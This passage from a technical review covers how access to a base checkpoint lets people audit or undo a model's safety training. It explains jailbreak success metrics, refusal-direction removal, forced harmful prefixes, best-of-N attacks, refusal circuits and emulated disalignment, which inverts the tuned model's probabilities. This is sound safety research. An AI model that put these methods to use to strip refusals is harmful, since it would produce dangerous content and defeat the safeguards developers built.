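# Attacking and auditing safety training with a model's own base checkpoint

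## Base models, safety-tuned models and access to both

Developers build a chat assistant in two broad phases. They first train a neural network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, over trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. They then train that model further, on far less data, to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse harmful requests. This produces a safety-tuned model, or tuned model for short. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. Many developers publish both the base and tuned checkpoints, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them side by side.

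Someone with access to both the base model and the safety-tuned model can compare them to work out what safety training changed. An auditor can use the comparison to check whether the training did what its developer says it did, while an attacker can use it to undo the training or look for prompts that get past it.

### From text prediction to refusal

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the institute released every checkpoint and the training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of base training: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens that favor mathematics, code and question answering, and a shorter run on long documents. Three more stages turn the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, the model learns to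 imitate good answers to prompts. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, usually with direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Safety data is a small part of the post-training data for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3. About 90,000 of the 2.27 million fine-tuning prompts (4%) come from safety collections, as does about 6% of the preference data. The reinforcement learning data has no safety category.

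*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, teaches a model to refuse by training it on preferences between its own answers. For each harmful prompt, it samples three answers from the model. If these include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the two form a pair, with the refusal marked as preferred. Because both answers come from the model itself, the training changes the relative likelihood of two things it already does.

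The stage at which a model becomes safe is harder to identify. On the safety benchmarks that Ettinger and colleagues use, where higher is safer, the 32-billion-parameter chat version scores 92.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 89.5 at the end, so the later stages do not improve its score. The reasoning version of the same size goes from 64.8 to 68.8 over the same period. A later release of it, for which the institute extended reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, scores 83.6. Safety behavior can evidently change a lot during a stage, such as this one, whose data does not target it.

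Full sets of checkpoints are no longer rare. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, released six for one model, from the first pretraining checkpoint to the final reasoning model. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, found seven model lines with public base, fine-tuned, and preference- or reward-trained checkpoints. But Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open-weight model, has no public base. Sometimes the published base is closely related to the checkpoint the tuned model was trained from, but not identical to it. For SmolLM2, one of the seven lines, the stated parent of the fine-tuned release is a long-context checkpoint that differs from the published base.

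### Measuring refusal

A refusal is an answer that declines the request. To measure how often a model refuses, researchers need a set of harmful requests, a rule for how many answers to draw, and a judge that decides whether each answer counts as harmful. Common request sets are AdvBench and HarmBench. The usual summary number is the attack success rate, the share of requests on which an attack obtains the forbidden behavior. With $n$ requests, up to $K$ answers for each, and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for a success, it is

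$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\right],$$

where $q_i$ is a request and $y_{it}$ the $t$-th answer to it.

The crudest judge searches the answer for phrases such as "I can't". With one of these, Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared relatives of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful requests. The base model refused 21% of them, a version with supervised fine-tuning alone refused 99%, and Meta's finished Instruct model refused 98%. On harmless requests none of them refused more than 1%. (The middle model is not a step on the way to the last one. It is a separate fine-tune of the same base.)

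Other judges are classifiers trained for the purpose, or general chat models with written grading instructions. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the results in three ways. One attack, which translates each request into a language with little training data, succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under keyword matching, 94 under a trained classifier, and 4 (2.7%) under a chat model grading for specific and convincing content. Much of the gap arose because answers merely translated the request back into English, as did 31 of the 50 that the researchers read. Keyword matching counts these unhelpful answers as successes because they contain no refusal phrase.

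The judges differ in more than strictness. An attack that wraps requests in nested fiction scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the grading model, whereas translation scored higher with the classifier. Two of the three target models date from 2023, but their age hardly affects a disagreement between judges.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people rate answers on a five-step scale from outright refusal to full compliance, with partial compliance and above counting as harmful. Raters judged whether the model went along with the request, even if its instructions would fail in practice. A grader that requires specific, convincing content can therefore disagree with them about a vague but compliant answer without either being wrong.

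Judges also make errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) checked four judges against human labels on 596 answers. The classifier that comes with HarmBench caught 97% of the harmful answers, and 84% of what it flagged was harmful. Three small chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. People labelled about 45% of the answers harmful, but the figures imply a success rate of 53% with the classifier and 3% with the weakest chat model. An attack success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which judge was used. Gao did not test the strongest commercial models as judges or tune the grading instructions, so better judges surely exist.

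The number of attempts also affects the success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.01$, that is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 the same 50 unaltered requests 100 times each, at ordinary sampling settings. The grading model found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, while keyword matching reported at least one for all of them.

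Base models often answer with rambling or nonsense. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) noted in discussing their post *Base LLMs refuse too* that Pythia 12B, an older base model, does so frequently. A judge that only checks for refusal keywords counts nonsense as compliance, which can make a base model look more dangerous than it is.

### Outputs, activations and weights

Researchers compare a base model with its tuned version at three levels, which a toy model with a vocabulary of three tokens can illustrate.

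The first level is the output. At each step a model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Suppose that for the first token of its answer to a harmful request, the base model gives "Sure", "The" and "Sorry" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the tuned model gives them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9.

KL divergence turns the gap between two such lists into one number. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

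$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

With the tuned model as $P$ and the base model as $Q$, the example gives about 1.15 (using natural logarithms). The value would be zero if the two models agreed exactly, and they might nearly agree on a question about the weather. The order matters, since swapping the models gives about 1.39 with the same numbers.

KL divergence also appears inside the training itself. A standard way to write safety training, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, take as their starting point, is as a search for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

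$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y|x)\right),$$

where $r$ is a reward for good answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The second term charges the model for drifting away from its base. Not every developer still does this explicitly. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty from their reinforcement learning stage and found no harm to training.

The second level is the activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at every layer for every token position. Instella-MoE has 27 layers and its vectors have 2,048 entries each, so a ten-token prompt produces 270 vectors. In a toy model with two entries per vector, suppose the average activation is (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference, (2, 0), is a candidate refusal direction, meaning a direction whose presence makes a tuned model refuse. Subtracting the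 part of an activation $h$ that lies along this direction leaves $h - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}h$, where $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length one. In the toy model, (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified one such direction in each of 13 open-weight chat models.

The third level is the weights. The weight difference Δ lists how much each weight changed between the base model and the tuned model. For example, if a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.53 in the tuned model, its entry in Δ is 0.03. Adding Δ to the base model's weights reproduces the tuned model exactly, so Δ is a complete record of what the second phase changed, but it is very hard to interpret.

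### The base model as an oracle

In computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers a question that would otherwise be hard to settle. The base model can serve as an oracle for what the safety-tuned model would have done without safety training, because anyone with access to the base model can give it the same text and see how it responds.

The most direct way to use the base model is as a reference: one computes the same quantity in both models and attributes the difference to the training. Emulated disalignment, the attack by Zhou and colleagues, does this with output probabilities, and audits do it at all three levels. One can also run both models on the same text, copy an activation from the base model, and put it in the same place in the tuned model. This works only if the two models encode information in compatible ways, which they largely do. When Du and colleagues transplanted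 activations for simple true and false statements, the tuned model could almost always use the base model's activations.

Someone with access to both models can fine-tune the safety-tuned model until its outputs match the base model's again. The base model or another early checkpoint can also make it easier to search for an adversarial suffix, a string that makes a model do what it was trained not to do. Automated searches often stall on a model that refuses firmly, but they can start on a checkpoint with weaker refusal and then continue on the tuned model from the result.

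Which of these are open to someone depends on what they hold.

| What the person holds | Reference to contrast with | Donor of activations | Target to train toward | Starting point for a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets of weights | Yes, at all three levels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output probabilities of both models | Yes, for outputs only | No | No | Only for searches that need no gradients |
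| An ancestor's weights only | No | No | No | Yes, if the prompts still work on the tuned model |
| The tuned weights only | No | No | No | No |

For the second row, contrasting outputs as Zhou and colleagues do requires two models that share a vocabulary and access to the probability of every token in it, so a service that returns only text does not qualify. The third row describes a company that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result private. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) study this case in *One Leak Away*, where the attacker knows which public model the company started from but never gets to query the private one.

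The last row does not mean that the tuned weights are safe on their own. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organization FAR.AI, strips refusal from tuned models by fine-tuning them or removing the refusal direction, and neither method needs a base model. So the debate over releasing base weights depends on what they add for someone who could already remove refusal without them.

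The base model is also an imperfect oracle, because it lacks training in conversation, mathematics and following instructions as well as safety training. Comparing it directly with the tuned model mixes the effects of all of these. Safety prompts make up only 4% of the prompts used to tune Olmo 3, so most of the change has nothing directly to do with refusal. A "helpful-only" model, which developers train to follow instructions and comply with every request, harmful or not, is a better comparison for isolating the effect of safety training. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* notes that such models are important for testing dangerous capabilities, since ordinary tuned models often refuse the test questions. But it also found that helpful-only training can have side effects of its own, and public releases of base and tuned models seldom include a helpful-only version.

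### What counts as a base model

Researchers use "base" and "pretrained" loosely, which changes what their results mean. Zhou and colleagues define a pretrained model as any model before safety training. This includes true base models such as Llama-2, but also Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model whose makers gave it no safety guidelines. Tan and colleagues use "pretrained" even more loosely, for models such as Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8b-Instruct, which have been through instruction and safety training and already refuse harmful requests. They measure how well an attack on one tuned model transfers to further fine-tunes of it. Their results are evidence about the danger of publishing a tuned model, but only weak evidence about the danger of publishing a base model.

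The label on the other checkpoint can also mislead. "Instruct" means only that the model was instruction-tuned. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complies with roughly 70% of clearly harmful requests. Comparing a model like that with its base reveals little about safety training because the model has had little of it.

Even a true base checkpoint may already have been trained on refusals. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in the midtraining of the Olmo 3 base models. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) adds to the pretraining text dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) uses pretraining to teach a model to reflect on safety, and one version of the method cuts attack success on the resulting base model from 9.9% to 1.0% before any fine-tuning. A base model like this no longer shows how the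 model would behave without safety training, because it has already had some.

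## What the base model does alone and what safety training changes

Anyone who downloads a base model already has a model without safety training. An attack that uses the base model against its tuned version therefore has to provide something more, which in practice means the tuned model's skills, such as following instructions, reasoning and using tools, without its refusals. How much those skills help an attacker depends on how the base model responds to direct requests for harmful content.

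### The base model as a baseline

Early base models tended to ramble instead of answering, and many people treated this as a safeguard. *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested that belief on five base models from 2023, including Llama-2 at up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers posed 240 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 on obedience to the request, clarity, accuracy, depth and detail.

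Given only the request, the base models averaged between 2.2 and 3.1. When the researchers put a few worked examples of harmful questions and answers before the request, the averages rose to between 3.8 and 4.3. The researchers also fine-tuned the chat versions of the same models on harmful data, which averaged between 3.0 and 3.9. In all five cases, the base model with examples scored higher than the fine-tuned chat model, without any fine-tuning of its own.

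The averages measure danger poorly, though, because even a refusal earns points for clarity and accuracy. With a fixed prompt meant to make it act like a safe assistant, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored 1.22 for obedience, close to the minimum, but its average was 3.29, higher than the 3.13 it got with the bare request. On obedience alone, it scored 3.55 with the bare request and 4.22 with harmful examples, while the fine-tuned chat model scored 3.14. So the base model was already fairly obedient without examples, and the examples mostly added depth and detail.

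Newer base models probably need less of this help. Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that the developers of Qwen2 mixed instruction data into its pretraining, and the post found that the base version of Qwen 1.5 could already follow a chat format.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, measured the gap between a base model and its tuned version on Qwen2.5-7B. The attack was best-of-N jailbreaking, which alters a request at random many times and keeps trying until some version gets an answer. Biroli models the chance that a single attempt succeeds as

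$$p = \min\left(1,\; e^{-\alpha - \eta/T}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a barrier that belongs to the request, $\eta$ is a further barrier that varies at random from one altered version to the next, and $T$ is the sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's choice of words is. Averaging $p$ over the altered versions gives an effective barrier $E = -\log \bar{p}$ for each request. The mean of $E$ was 0.72 for the base model and 4.40 for the tuned one. Since $e^{-0.72} \approx 0.49$ and $e^{-4.40} \approx 0.012$, an attempt on a typical request succeeded about half the time against the base model and about once in 80 tries against the tuned model. Biroli concludes that the base model has "essentially no barrier".

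The paper also reports that tuning multiplied the average $\alpha$ by 3.8, from 0.56 to 2.14. That ratio is less informative than it looks, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a tuned model, has an average $\alpha$ of only 0.47, lower than the Qwen base model's. The Llama model's resistance comes almost entirely from $\eta$, and its effective barrier is 2.75.

The base model's 49% success rate is also probably too high. An automated judge scored the answers, and when people checked a sample from a smaller tuned Qwen model, they agreed with only 14% of the judge's harmful flags. Biroli repeated the analysis with a stricter judge for two tuned Qwen models, but not for the study's only base model. Biroli also set the strength of the random alterations separately for each model, so the two Qwen figures may not come from identical attacks. The gap between 49% and 1% is large enough that a good deal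 of this kind of error would not eliminate it, but its exact size is unreliable.

Measured rates of harmful answers without any attack also vary widely. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 as judge, found that base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests and base Gemma-7B to 85.4%. The rates for the tuned versions were 0% and 2.1%. On HarmBench, *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured 48% for base Llama-3-8B, 33% for base Qwen2.5-7B and 42% for base Mistral-7B. Someone with only the base weights can therefore often, but not always, get harmful answers. To improve on that, an attack on the tuned model has to beat these rates or produce better answers.

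### Where the outputs diverge

Qi and colleagues also asked where in an answer the tuned model departs from its base. They paired each of their 330 requests with a harmful answer, which they had obtained from a jailbroken GPT-3.5, and gave the same text to both models. At each token position $k$ they computed

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right),$$

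where $x$ is the request and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. In other words, once a harmful answer is under way, the tuned model continues it much as the base model would.

Conversely, when the researchers forced the base models to begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let them continue freely, harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Both models had already learned in pretraining to continue a refusal once it had begun. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its answers begin. The tuned models did begin their answers in very uniform ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests.

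Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and attribute it to the training data. People who write example answers for fine-tuning hardly ever write one that starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. When the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer, the tuned models' rate of harmful completions rose with the number of tokens supplied, from near zero to over 50%.

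*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for the same pattern. A language model tends to continue a text the way it began, which the paper calls autoregressive consistency. Training has little effect on a token that is already nearly certain, because a token's probability $p$ responds to a change in its own logit at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already gives its later tokens probabilities close to 1, so most of the training signal goes to the early tokens that start the refusal. The paper proves versions of this for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, assuming that the base model has this consistency.

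*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) found the same decline over the course of the answer using a different measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats the two models symmetrically.

Later work refined the idea of "the first few tokens" by showing that the choice between refusing and complying stays open for several tokens. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, forced Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to begin with a short agreeable phrase, which cut its refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon then added to the activations a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding it over the first half of the response (the forced phrase and about seven more tokens) restored refusal to 42%, as much as adding it over the whole response (41%). Adding it over the second half brought refusal to only 6%, even at double strength,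 and adding it at a single position at the start of the answer brought refusal to 9%.

Kwon's next experiment used the base model as a control. A forced opening might work by switching off a safety mechanism, or simply because language models continue text. To find out which, Kwon blocked the early part of the response from attending to the forced phrase.

| Model | Harmful content with the forced phrase | After blocking attention to the phrase | After blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere |
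|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, tuned | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The block affected the base models in the same way, though they have no safety training to switch off, so most of the phrase's power comes from ordinary text continuation. After safety training, more of the probability that the block took from the harmful continuation went to refusal words, with a score of 0.24 in the tuned model against 0.03 in the base model. Someone who tested only the tuned model could easily have mistaken the whole effect for a safety mechanism breaking down.

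The early concentration also depends on how developers train a model, and models that reason before answering can lack it. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models to work through the safety of a request, and reports a KL divergence from the base model that stays high throughout the response on safety prompts and very low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment of the conversation before it commits to a decision. The divergence between versions with and without the safety training spreads across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Both papers measure their own methods, which were designed to produce such a pattern, so they show that it's possible but not that it's common. A high divergence late in the answer also doesn't guarantee a robust model, although Qi and colleagues found that deepening the training in this way often helped against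 common attacks.

### Refusal before safety training

The base models in these experiments could already continue a refusal, and some also start one on their own. *Base LLMs refuse too* tested three base models on 100 harmful requests and found that they refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Adding a refusal direction to the base models' activations raised the refusal rate above 88%. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in base Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B.

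One possible source of these refusals is text written by ChatGPT, which spread across the web after 2022 and into later pretraining data. That can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1 7B, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half the requests. Its refusals were different, though, in that they were short and blunt. When the researchers steered the model with its own refusal direction, it often generated statements that it didn't understand the request or know how to help, and removing the direction didn't stop it from refusing. The prompt also has a large effect. Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a plain dialogue format and 100% when the prompt introduced a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were also statements that it didn't understand or know how to help. An assistant in such a text would usually turn down a harmful request,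 so a refusal is a likely continuation.

Researchers disagree about how much of the tuned model's refusal mechanism is already present in the base model. Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from each of four chat models and measured how strongly activations pointed along it in both the chat model and its base model, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The base models showed nearly the same pattern as the chat models, high on harmful instructions and low on harmless ones, although they didn't reliably refuse. They concluded that safety training repurposes a direction that pretraining had already created.

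Du and colleagues computed a separate refusal direction in each model and reached a different conclusion. The two directions differed. The tuned model's direction worked in the base model, but the base model's direction had little effect in the tuned model. By contrast, the direction for telling true statements from false ones hardly changed between the models and worked when moved from either one to the other.

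The two results can both be true. Suppose that activations have two entries, that the tuned model's refusal direction is (1, 0), and that the base model's average harmful and harmless activations differ by (2, 5). The base activations separate by 2 along the tuned direction, and Arditi and colleagues measured this kind of separation. But the base model's own direction is (2, 5), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.37 with (1, 0). A base model can therefore represent the information that the tuned model later uses, but give it little weight.

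More recent studies mostly support the view that tuning builds much of the mechanism. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared the base and tuned refusal directions across several model families and found a similarity about twice what chance would produce. It describes the base version as a weak precursor and the tuned version as largely a product of post-training. The tuned direction is also separate from the model's grasp of morality. Removing it from Olmo 3 cut refusals from 25% to zero but changed the moral judgment score by only 0.02. In the reasoning models, the direction was less related to moral content than an ordinary moral direction was, even where the refusal signal peaked during reasoning.

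Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the low similarity between base and tuned directions. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), repeated estimates of the same direction had a similarity above 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The exception was tuned Qwen3-8B, where the similarity was only 0.7 to 0.8 in some layers.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) narrows down when the change happens, using the public checkpoints of an OLMo model. The base checkpoint rarely refused, and the refusal direction computed from it had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly every harmful prompt in the test and had a working refusal direction. That direction stayed closely aligned with the final model's through the later stages, although removing it had a bigger effect then. Each stage changed both the data and the training method, so the comparison can't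 separate their effects.

Yu and colleagues looked for something more specific than a direction. They searched base models for a refusal circuit: a small set of neurons that refuses when it runs alone and whose removal leaves a model that complies. In simplified form, their search minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(C) = a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(C) + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{comply}}(\bar{C}) + \lambda\,|C|,$$

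where $C$ is the circuit, $\bar{C}$ is the rest of the candidate neurons and $|C|$ is the circuit's size. The first two terms are low when $C$ reproduces refusals and $\bar{C}$ reproduces harmful answers. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, and the search only chooses which neurons to keep.

In three base models, circuits with less than 1% of these neurons refused every harmful request in a separate test set, while the full base models refused between 16% and 48% of them. Deleting the circuits raised attack success on HarmBench from 48% to 91% for Llama-3-8B, from 33% to 89% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 42% to 88% for Mistral-7B. Deleting the same number of random neurons had much less effect.

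Choosing neurons to fit examples of refusal is itself a kind of training, so the search may have assembled some of the circuit instead of finding it. The search rewarded the same two behaviors that the tests later measured, although the tests used new requests. The circuits also aren't unique, since independent searches of the same checkpoint produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.26, where 1 means identical.

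That complicates the next claim, that circuits drift during safety training. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for safety and searched each checkpoint for a circuit, starting from the previous checkpoint's circuit. The overlap between neighboring checkpoints fell from 0.98 to 0.78, and the overlap between the original circuit and those several steps later was about 0.60. This starting point partly accounts for the high overlap, and a search from scratch might have found quite different neurons at any checkpoint.

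The researchers found better evidence that the circuits matter when they restricted safety training to those circuits. For Llama-3-8B, this lowered attack success to an average of 5.5% over four runs, compared with 20.3% when they trained an equal number of random neurons. The other two models showed smaller gaps in the same direction.

A base model recognizes harmful requests and has some tendency to refuse them, and safety training makes that tendency strong and dependable. An attacker could therefore aim for fewer refusals than the base model gives. A method that returned a tuned model exactly to its base's behavior would also restore the base's own refusals, which the circuit deletions suggest can block a sizable share of requests.

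### Separating safety from the rest of post-training

Post-training teaches much besides safety, so a gap between a base model and its tuned version can be hard to attribute. *ShallowDefend* shows this unusually clearly because it compares the base with two post-trained versions, one with safety training and one without. Both versions diverged sharply from the base at the first token and stayed apart from it throughout, because they had learned to write an assessment first, while the base starts answering immediately. They differed from each other mainly around the assessment and decision. Someone comparing only the base and the finished model could have mistaken the large gap at the first token for an effect of safety training. The same mistake is possible with any reasoning model that opens its answers with reasoning its base wouldn't write.

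A helpful-only model $\pi_{\text{help}}$, with the same post-training except for safety, makes the separation exact. For any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$,

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{help}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{help}}(y|x)}.$$

Only the last term measures safety training. In the earlier three-token example, the probability that the answer to a harmful request began with "Sorry" was 0.2 for the base model and 0.9 for the tuned model. Suppose that training for helpfulness alone would have lowered the probability from 0.2 to 0.05. The total change is then $\log(0.9/0.2) \approx 1.50$, made up of $-1.39$ from helpfulness training and $+2.89$ from safety training. Comparing the tuned model with the base model would therefore understate the effect of safety training by about half, and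 with other numbers it could overstate the effect.

The tokens whose probabilities differ most between the two models also reflect this mixture. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares the probabilities that an instruct model and its base give to each token on harmful questions, calls those with the largest gaps "safety tokens", and protects them during later fine-tuning. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* looks instead for tokens to which the base model still gives the higher probability. Most of these are formatting and punctuation, and few are harmful in themselves. A large gap in probability can therefore reflect style as easily as safety behavior.

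Du and colleagues mapped where the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B store simple facts, and the two models' maps had correlations above 0.98. But activations from the tuned model often failed to work in the base model, which suggests that post-training had added new ways of representing those facts. The experiments did not involve harmful requests.

*SAVeR²* partly corrects for this by measuring the same gap on harmless prompts and checking how much larger it is on harmful ones. This removes changes that affect all prompts alike, but not changes in tone or layout that appear only on sensitive topics and have nothing to do with refusing. Comparing two models that differ in only one training step avoids this problem, but researchers mostly have to train such pairs themselves.

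### Tuned models that refuse alike

Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, trained matched pairs of models to test whether refusal rates fully measure a tuned model's safety. They took two copies of the same Qwen1.5 model and gave one safety training on 1,000 examples. They trained the other on 1,000 harmful examples first, then gave it the same safety training. Both copies had attack success rates below 0.5% on HarmBench afterward, so they would appear equally safe on an ordinary safety test.

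The researchers then trained both copies on harmful examples again and measured how quickly safety broke down. The table gives average attack success over three runs.

| Model size | Harmful examples in the last step | Safety training only | Harmful training first, then safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 200 | 18.5% | 25.4% |
| 0.5 billion | 1,000 | 26.7% | 29.6% |
| 4 billion | 200 | 32.9% | 44.8% |
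| 4 billion | 1,000 | 40.7% | 41.0% |
| 7 billion | 200 | 43.3% | 47.3% |
| 7 billion | 1,000 | 45.8% | 51.5% |

The copy with the harmful past lost its safety faster at first. The gap was clearest in the 4-billion-parameter model, where it was about 12 percentage points after 200 examples but was gone by 800. At 7 billion parameters, the early gap was 4 points, which is less than the standard deviation between runs of more than 7 points. Both copies lost their safety quickly, so their different histories affected how fast they lost it much more than whether they did.

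Yang and colleagues also looked for a trace of that history before the last step. Their probe translates the activations behind a refusal into the 20 vocabulary words most strongly associated with them, and a language model then counts how many name a harmful goal or a means to it. The copies with a harmful past averaged more such words at all three sizes, but the differences were small, at most about 0.11 of a word out of 20. In the smallest model, the difference disappeared when the translation left out the step that carries each activation forward to the final layer.

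The original checkpoint made the trace easier to see. In a test with one run per size, the researchers translated both copies' activations with a single map fitted to the original model, instead of a separate map for each copy. The difference rose from 0.12 to 0.30 words at 4 billion parameters and from 0.10 to 0.24 at 7 billion. An auditor who has the earlier checkpoint can therefore compare both models against a common reference, which in this test made clearer a difference in training history that was not visible in their refusal rates.

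## Contrasting the output probabilities of the two models

Safety training shifts a model's output probabilities away from those of its base model. Someone who can read both sets of probabilities can shift the base model's probabilities in the opposite direction and sample text from the result. Zhou and colleagues call this emulated disalignment because it imitates the result of training a model to be harmful, without any actual training. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2024 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

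### Reversing the reward

The derivation begins with the standard training objective, in which a model $\pi$ earns a reward $r(x,y)$ for its answers and pays for its KL divergence from the base model. For a single prompt $x$, a little algebra turns this into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}) = \log Z(x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

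where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ sum to one. The term $\log Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$. Ideal training therefore multiplies the base probability of every answer by the exponential of its reward.

If the tuned model is the result of such training, the same equation gives the reward back:

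$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)} + \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which answers get a higher reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) bases the DPO training method on this identity, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents it as the method's key idea.

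Applying the identity to a published pair of models raises a complication. The reference model in Rafailov and colleagues' derivation has already been through supervised fine-tuning, so it is not the raw base model, and developers often use several training stages with different objectives. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by noting that any fine-tuned model is the ideal solution for some reward, namely its own log ratio to the base. The identity then holds for every pair, but only by definition, and the recovered "reward" includes everything that post-training changed, such as tone and formatting, as well as safety.

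Zhou and colleagues checked that the log ratio at least partly reflects safety. They computed it for answers to harmful queries from Anthropic-HH, a collection of paired answers with human preferences. Safe answers tended to score higher than harmful ones in all the model families they plotted, although the plots cover only the lowest-scoring 15% of answers.

The attack keeps the same objective but flips the sign of the reward. Maximizing $-\alpha r$ minus the KL penalty, where $\alpha > 0$ sets the strength of the reversal, gives

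$$\pi_{\text{reversed}}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\,e^{-\alpha r(x,y)} \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)^{1+\alpha}}{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y|x)^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is the base model. As $\alpha$ grows, answers that training made rarer become more likely than in the base model, and those it made more common become less likely.

A vocabulary of three tokens shows the effect on the first token of an answer to a harmful request.

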